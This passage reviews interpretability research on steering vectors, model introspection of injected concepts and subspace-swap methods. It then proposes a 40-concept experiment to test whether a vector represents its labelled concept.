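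A vector that only made the model say "blue" would pass this test, so Savietto and colleagues ran a stricter one on images with several objects, using vectors for combinations such as "blue triangle". A swap succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. Swaps with the averaged vectors succeeded in 78%, 75% and 36% of cases in the three models, and swaps with the plain probes in at most 2%.

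The vectors also predicted mistakes in unsteered models. When asked whether a particular coloured shape was present in a crowded image, the models made more errors if another object's vector was similar to the target's. When the target was present, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.90 to −0.97. These correlations were computed on grouped trials, which makes them look stronger than they would be for single images. Side effects of steering cannot explain the result, because nothing was written into the models.

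### Whether one vector writes one concept

A vector that writes its intended concept may also write others. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tested for this by checking whether a vector adds the same thing to every answer. They computed one difference-in-means vector by contrasting answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, and another by contrasting answers labelled severely harmful in a safety dataset with answers labelled safe. They wrote each vector into Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, halfway and three quarters of the way through each model.

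For each of 128 instructions, a judge compared the unsteered answer with answers at three strengths and described the main concept that steering had added. A text-embedding model turned each description into a vector eᵢ, and the measure of purity is

purity = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of instructions

A vector that added an identically described concept every time would score 1.

In seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, difference in means scored between 0.14 and 0.24. Hiramatsu and colleagues then trained a small autoencoder on the differences between matched activations to split each vector into components. In those seven combinations, the components' purity averaged 0.29 to 0.55. The judges had already discarded components that were irrelevant or hard to describe, which favours the autoencoder in this comparison. Filtering randomly chosen difference vectors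 in the same way accounted for part of the gain, but the autoencoder's components still did better in most settings.

In the remaining combination, the "unsafe" vector at layer 13 of Qwen scored 0.504, above its components' average of 0.438. Steering with it produced text mostly about cyberattacks, which are only one kind of unsafe content. A vector with high purity therefore has a consistent effect, but that effect may not match its label. Low purity doesn't necessarily mean a vector is bad, because a good vector for a broad concept such as disease might produce text about diabetes in one answer and liver cirrhosis in the next, which the measure would count as inconsistency.

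Removing a component gives better evidence that the vectors are mixtures. Some components of the "unsafe" vectors made the model call a request illegal or hold back details, the opposite of what the label suggests. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one such component from the vector at layer 13 of Qwen and measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the original vector and 0.352 with the edited vector. Removing such a component at the later layer of each model made little difference.

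### Asking the model what someone has written

In the experiments so far, the researcher or a judge identifies the concept, but in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked the steered model to identify it. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey wrote this vector into the model from just before the question until the end of the answer.

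An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was written at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials where no vector was written, it never reported an injected thought. When the vector was written at later layers, the model sometimes said the concept word without reporting an injected thought. In one answer, it denied detecting an injected thought, mentioned amphitheatres for no apparent reason, and then said it did detect one.

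*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test with 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and measured detection separately from naming. Detection is the share of trials in which the model reports an injected thought. For forced naming, the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that there was an injected thought, and the model completed it by saying what the thought was about.

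Detection peaked for writes in the middle layers, while forced naming kept improving towards the late layers. Layer 37 gave the best combined result. On a sample of 100 concepts, the model detected writes at that layer in 39.5% of trials and named the concept in 57.7% when forced to. The results also depended heavily on strength. At half the strength, the model detected only 10.8% of writes across all the concepts, and both detected and named 4.6%. Concepts that were easy to detect were also easy to name, but only when the write was in the middle-to-late layers.

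### Whether the vector simply raises the word

A model can name an injected concept without recognising anything. If the vector for "bread" overlaps with the direction that produces the word "bread", adding the vector raises that word's logit directly. Suppose the word has a 1% probability after "the thought is about". Raising its logit by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20 and increases its probability to 17%, enough to look like occasional success. Lindsey gives a similar example with "love", and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* accepts that a late write can produce the word this way. This would explain why forced naming works better at late layers.

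Lindsey's main reply is that the model must report an injected thought before naming it, and a push towards "bread" does not by itself produce a yes. The push might produce one indirectly, if saying yes were the easiest route to mentioning bread. Lindsey therefore told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention bread. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. On Gemma, detection also stayed moderate, with no false positives, after the same change to the prompt and after another that penalised any mention of a concept. To check for a general bias towards yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers.

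These replies are better evidence that the model detected the injected concept than that it identified it. Once the model has answered yes, it would normally name a concept next, and the vector can supply that name by directly making the concept's words more likely.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during an earlier turn of the conversation and stopped before the answer began, so the model generated no tokens under steering. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection rose from 0.3% by default to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. In this setup, the vector cannot act directly on the answer's residual stream, but it can still influence the answer through the cached keys and values. Attention could carry the word "bread" forward this way, so a weaker form of the direct explanation remains possible.

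Another option is to ask for an answer unrelated to the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) wrote a concept vector at one of ten positions and prompted the model to identify the position. All three models tested did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the concept word replaced the token at a position and no vector was written, so an out-of-place word is not enough to explain the result. However, the task does not require the model to identify the concept.

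A model may detect an injected vector even when the vector stands for no known concept. Lindsey's random vectors led the model to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much longer than the concept vectors. The words the model then gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model and sorted each report into correct, wrong or vague. The models often detected that something was unusual but made up what it was.

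Internal measurements on Gemma also suggest that detection and naming rely on largely different mechanisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found features in later layers that favour the answer "No" and become less active when a vector is written in. Resetting up to 200 of these features to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Many different directions can switch these features off, which fits the results with random vectors.

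Some of Lindsey's examples are harder to explain as the vector pushing the model directly toward a word. One vector came from the contrast between text in capitals and ordinary text, and Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as related to loudness or shouting. The text used to make the vector did not need to contain either word. But Lindsey picked these examples by hand, and in the main test every vector came from a prompt that contained the word the model had to produce. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recorded its vectors at the noun itself, which probably captures even more of the particular word.

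### How reading, writing and naming differ

The linear probes on AxBench and in the image experiment could read concepts but hardly write them. Conversely, the directions that write the names of mathematical concepts read those concepts only weakly, and only about a paragraph before the name appears. In the naming tests, random vectors produced detection without a meaningful name, and late writes produced the word without detection. Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of success at another, even for the same vector and label.

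Reading and writing do coincide for some concepts, including colours, emotions and the autoencoder features that closely match a forum tag. The mathematical study suggests that this is because a difference in means can write only the ways in which a concept's texts differ from others in their most likely next words. Emotional texts differ in tone, which affects almost every word, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective that would be the same for any concept. If this is right, steering should work better for techniques with their own vocabulary, such as induction with its "base case", and at points where the next word could name an object. Nobody has tested this yet, but it would explain why a vector can carry information about a concept and still leave the text unchanged.

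## A labelled-concept experiment that would test meaning

A vector can pass one of the tests for reading, writing and naming but fail the other two, so a test of meaning needs several predictions that only the intended concept would jointly satisfy. The experiment proposed below uses 40 concepts, and each part addresses one way a vector could succeed without representing its concept.

### Choosing the concepts and the texts

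The 40 concepts are grouped into eight families of five closely related concepts. One family might be weather (rain, snow, fog, hail and drought), and another unpleasant emotions (anger, envy, shame, fear and disgust). A vector that produces any kind of bad weather would look like a perfect "hail" vector if the only alternatives were unrelated concepts such as envy and arithmetic. A few families should be abstract, since difference-in-means vectors have so far worked much better for emotions than for mathematical concepts.

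Researchers define each concept and label every text before they run the model, so that nobody can adjust a definition to fit its vector's effects. Independent readers check that each text contains its concept and none of the four related concepts.

The texts for all 40 concepts should have the same authors, lengths and mix of genres, and half of them should avoid the concept's name. This rules out the possibility that a vector represents an author's style or a single word instead of the concept. If the test uses questions, "yes" should be correct half the time, and the answer letters should swap meanings in half the examples. This balancing is needed even if the vector is also compared with random vectors. When Yuan and Vlachos wrote random vectors of the same length, the answers did not change, so their own vector would have passed that comparison even though it mainly favoured one answer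 label.

Each concept has 300 texts. Researchers compute its vector from the first 100, compute an independent second vector from another 100 by different authors, and keep the last 100 for testing. They use one set of 50 neutral prompts to choose the layer, token positions and relative strength, then fix these settings for all 40 vectors and run the final test on a separate set of 50 neutral prompts. Tuning the strength separately for each concept would make the vectors hard to compare.

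### The table of written and measured concepts

The model answers 50 test prompts with each of the 40 vectors written into it in turn, which gives 2,000 answers. Judges who don't know which vector produced an answer rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it expresses each of the 40 concepts. Subtracting the ratings of unsteered answers to the same prompts, then averaging over the 50 prompts, gives a table with one row for each concept written and one column for each concept measured.

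Of its 1,600 cells, 40 lie on the diagonal, where the written and measured concepts are the same. Another 160 pair a concept with a relative, and 1,400 pair it with an unrelated concept. Let D, R and U be the average changes in these groups. D − R measures how specific the effect is, R − U measures how far it spreads through the family, and U measures general disturbance. These invented results show three possibilities:

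| Kind of effect | Same concept, D | Relatives, R | Unrelated, U | D − R | R − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disturbance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad topic | 20 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Specific concept | 30 | 6 | 1 | 24 | 5 |

Even a perfect vector might not give R = 0, because judges may see some rain in a story about hail. They should also rate the labelled test texts as a baseline. If those texts score 60 for their own concept and 12 for its relatives, the ratio is 0.2, the same as in the last row of the table. A much higher ratio under steering would suggest that the vector is broader than its label.

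Another simple check on D − R is whether it is positive in all eight families. If positive and negative differences were equally likely in each family, this would happen by chance in only 1 of 2⁸ = 256 experiments, or about 0.4% of the time.

### How many correct matches to require

The table also allows a matching test, in which an algorithm pairs each vector with one label, using every label once, so that the sum of the chosen cells is as large as possible. Requiring different labels prevents one easily triggered concept from becoming the best match for many vectors. Subtracting each column's average before matching is also sensible.

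If the vectors carried no information about the labels, every pairing would be equally likely. Each vector would have a 1 in 40 chance of getting its own label, so the expected number of correct matches would be 40 × 1/40 = 1. For this many concepts, the probability of exactly k matches is very close to 1/(e · k!), which gives

P(5 or more) = 1 − (1/e)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.0037

Five correct matches would therefore be strong evidence against random pairing, since they occur only about 0.4% of the time.

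However, they would not be evidence of specific concepts. If every vector identified its family perfectly but carried no information about which of the family's five concepts it came from, random pairing within each family would give one correct match on average, or eight across the eight families. Five or more matches would then occur about 90% of the time. Reaching the same 0.4% level against this explanation would take 17 matches out of 40.

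Even 17 matches would support a claim about the vectors as a set, not about each one. If researchers test every concept separately at the 5% level, about two of the 40 will pass by chance. Anyone particularly interested in the "fear" vector should say so before the experiment and give it more test prompts.

### More tests of the same vectors

The controls should include random vectors matched in length and site, and vectors computed after shuffling the labels. Shuffling across all 40 concepts removes family and concept information, while shuffling only within families keeps the shared topic. If vectors from the within-family shuffles work as well as the real ones, the effect comes from the topic. Researchers should repeat each kind of shuffle several times.

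The second set of vectors tests whether the result depends on one collection of texts. Each vector and its counterpart in the first set should have their strongest effect on the same concept, and their cosine similarity should be higher with each other than with the vectors for related concepts. Similar effects with a low cosine similarity would suggest that several directions produce the same behaviour. Agreement on both measures is better evidence, although both sets could share an error from the method itself.

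For the transfer test, researchers compute the vectors from open-ended English text, then write them into the model while it answers questions in another language or in multiple-choice format. Repeating the table under these conditions tests whether the vectors carry the concept or the original format. Opiełka and colleagues also found that when vectors for the same relation came from different formats, the resulting next-token probabilities agreed more closely for concept vectors than for function vectors. But when they searched for influential attention heads by copying activations from one format into another, they again found the function-vector heads. A failed transfer therefore shows that a vector mixes concept and format, but the model could still have a more general representation.

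Addition alone cannot test whether the model normally uses the direction. If s is the unit vector for a concept and m is the average of h · s over neutral texts, the direction's contribution can be set to a neutral level:

h′ = h − (h · s − m)s

Researchers apply this while prompting the model for each concept, which gives a second 40 by 40 table. The intended concept should weaken more than related concepts do, and more than it does when they remove a random direction. If the concept remains, the result is ambiguous, because the model may also represent it elsewhere.

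Finally, a mediation test measures how much of the steering effect passes through particular components. Researchers use the selection prompts to identify later components that respond to the vector, then hold those components at their unsteered values during the final test. The resulting drop in the effect is the share that passed through them. Oskin traced 86% of an effect through single trained units with a similar test, but a broad concept will probably involve many components. The same components should also matter when the concept appears without steering. If disabling them in that case changes nothing, steering probably works through components that the model does not ordinarily use for the concept.

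### Swapping one attribute between two inputs

Steering can push an activation further than any text would. A swap doesn't require choosing a strength, because the difference between two real inputs determines the size of the change. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a successful swap makes a model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people in Paris speak French.

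Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from such cases. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. To swap a city's continent, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" as the base input and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source. The states at the last token of each city's name are h_base and h_source, and the model continues from

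h′ = h_base + P Pᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace supposed to hold the continent. Everything outside that subspace keeps its base value. The swap succeeds if the model answers "Asia", and the same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer "French" unchanged.

Distributed alignment search keeps the model's weights fixed and learns P by gradient descent, so that the swapped state produces the source's attribute, such as "Asia". Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains P to leave the other attributes unchanged. They scored each method by averaging how often the intended attribute changes correctly (Cause) and how often the others stay unchanged (Iso). The results are from Llama 2 7B, an older model.

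| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task version | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that does nothing would score about 50%, because it leaves the target attribute unchanged but preserves all the others. The sparse autoencoder was therefore no better than leaving the model alone, and the gains of the two learned methods are smaller than they first appear.

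Some attributes were also hard to separate. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude changed together, even with the multi-task method. Language and continent were much easier to separate. The country subspace became more specific with depth. Its Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, but Iso rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. A researcher who checked only whether the intended attribute changed could therefore choose too early a layer.

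The proposed experiment can reduce the problem of linked attributes by pairing every emotion with every kind of weather. If the base describes anger in the rain and the source describes fear in the fog, swapping the emotion should produce fear in the rain. The difference between the "fear" and "anger" steering vectors, scaled to unit length, can serve as the single column of P, which tests the computed vectors themselves. One direction may be too few, since the multi-task method reached high scores with about 4% of Llama's dimensions, or roughly 160 directions.

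Combining parts of two real activations can produce an unrealistic one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a disc of radius r that contains all natural activations. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at 1.41r from the centre. They measured such shifts for mean differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. A shift doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on the rest of the model, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway. The experiment should therefore compare the distances between altered and natural activations with the distances among natural activations.

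### The objection from dormant pathways

A successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses the chosen subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but stays at 0 on ordinary inputs.

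Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping only the third number gives the output 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap uses the difference in the first number to activate the second number, but the network never computes its output this way without the swap.

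Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, and had to name the recipient, Mary. They swapped information at layer 8 about the order of the names and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong name.

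| Part swapped | Feed-forward activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward activations, the disconnected part is what the block's output matrix maps to zero. Removing it eliminates most of the effect. Swapping the whole set of activations slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the three attention heads known to copy the name do not read, and removing it barely changes the effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual-stream direction as faithful. They also found an effective feed-forward direction after replacing that block's weights with random numbers, so finding one there does not require a trained mechanism.

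Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the test can reject a direction that both sides consider valid. In the copying network, the third number is the normal route, but part of its direction is also disconnected from the output. Removing that part lowers the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8.

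They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the feed-forward swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. The logit measure can show a large effect even when behaviour stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer doesn't change. A separate experiment on facts trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so its success is little evidence of general representations.

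The criticism of the factual experiment is persuasive. The experiment with names is harder to dismiss because Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates. They also argue that a partial effect matters when several components contribute to one answer. The comparison with the whole set of activations seems most informative because it shows that the feed-forward block does not normally pass on the effect that the learned direction produces.

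Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. To first order, swapping along a unit vector d changes the output by

(d · w)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the source and base states and w is the output's gradient. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. A direction halfway between the two vectors changes it by 1.21, because it leaves out another part that would have changed the output by −0.21. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions.

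At a site just before the output in each of 14 models, directions trained with the usual objective had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of swapping the whole state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training directions to match the effect of the whole-state swap, the resulting effect was a median of 3.0% from that target. The size of a learned effect therefore depends heavily on the training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole-state swap at the same site and not counting any excess over it as extra evidence for the concept.

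The check alone cannot settle the dispute. In the copying network, the suspicious direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues found other evidence that the model uses it. Researchers also need to know which components carry the effect and whether those components are active without steering.

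This objection applies less to difference-in-means vectors than to learned directions. If every natural activation has the same value along a dormant direction, both averages have that value too, and subtracting them cancels it. In the copying network, the difference between inputs 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), where the second number is zero. A strong write can still activate later components that are inactive on ordinary text, so the proposed experiment should include a weak write and the mediation test.

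### How to read the results

Researchers should agree on how to interpret the results before seeing them. The table applies only if the answers remain fluent and a specific effect would be large enough for the judges to notice.

| Pattern of results | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All concepts change by similar amounts, and random vectors do the same | General disturbance, with no useful control |
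| The intended concept rises reliably, but removal and swaps fail or the effect uses components that play no part without steering | Control only |
| The effect follows an answer label, author or format, and disappears with balanced or independently written texts | A correlated feature |
| The intended concept and its relatives rise together, with about eight correct matches, and shuffling within families changes little | A broad topic |
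| The intended concept rises well above its relatives, with at least 17 correct matches, and the effect passes the tests of transfer, removal, swapping, independent data and mediation | A specific concept |

Mixed results are likely. A vector might work in both languages and pass the swap test, yet removing it might leave the concept intact. The model may have several representations of the concept, so the positive results should still count as evidence even if removal fails. But a vector that succeeds only at adding the concept should be labelled "control only".

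Even if a direction passes every part of the test, other vectors could have the same effects, and the model may represent some of the concept outside that direction. The result applies only to the model, site and kinds of text tested.

The label could still be slightly wrong. A vector called "fear" might represent danger if almost every frightening text in the experiment also describes a threat. The label "fear" would still fit better than "anger", "envy", "shame" or "disgust", and the vector could pass every other test. Texts about fear without danger, and danger without fear, would distinguish the two, but the 40 concepts cannot include every close alternative.
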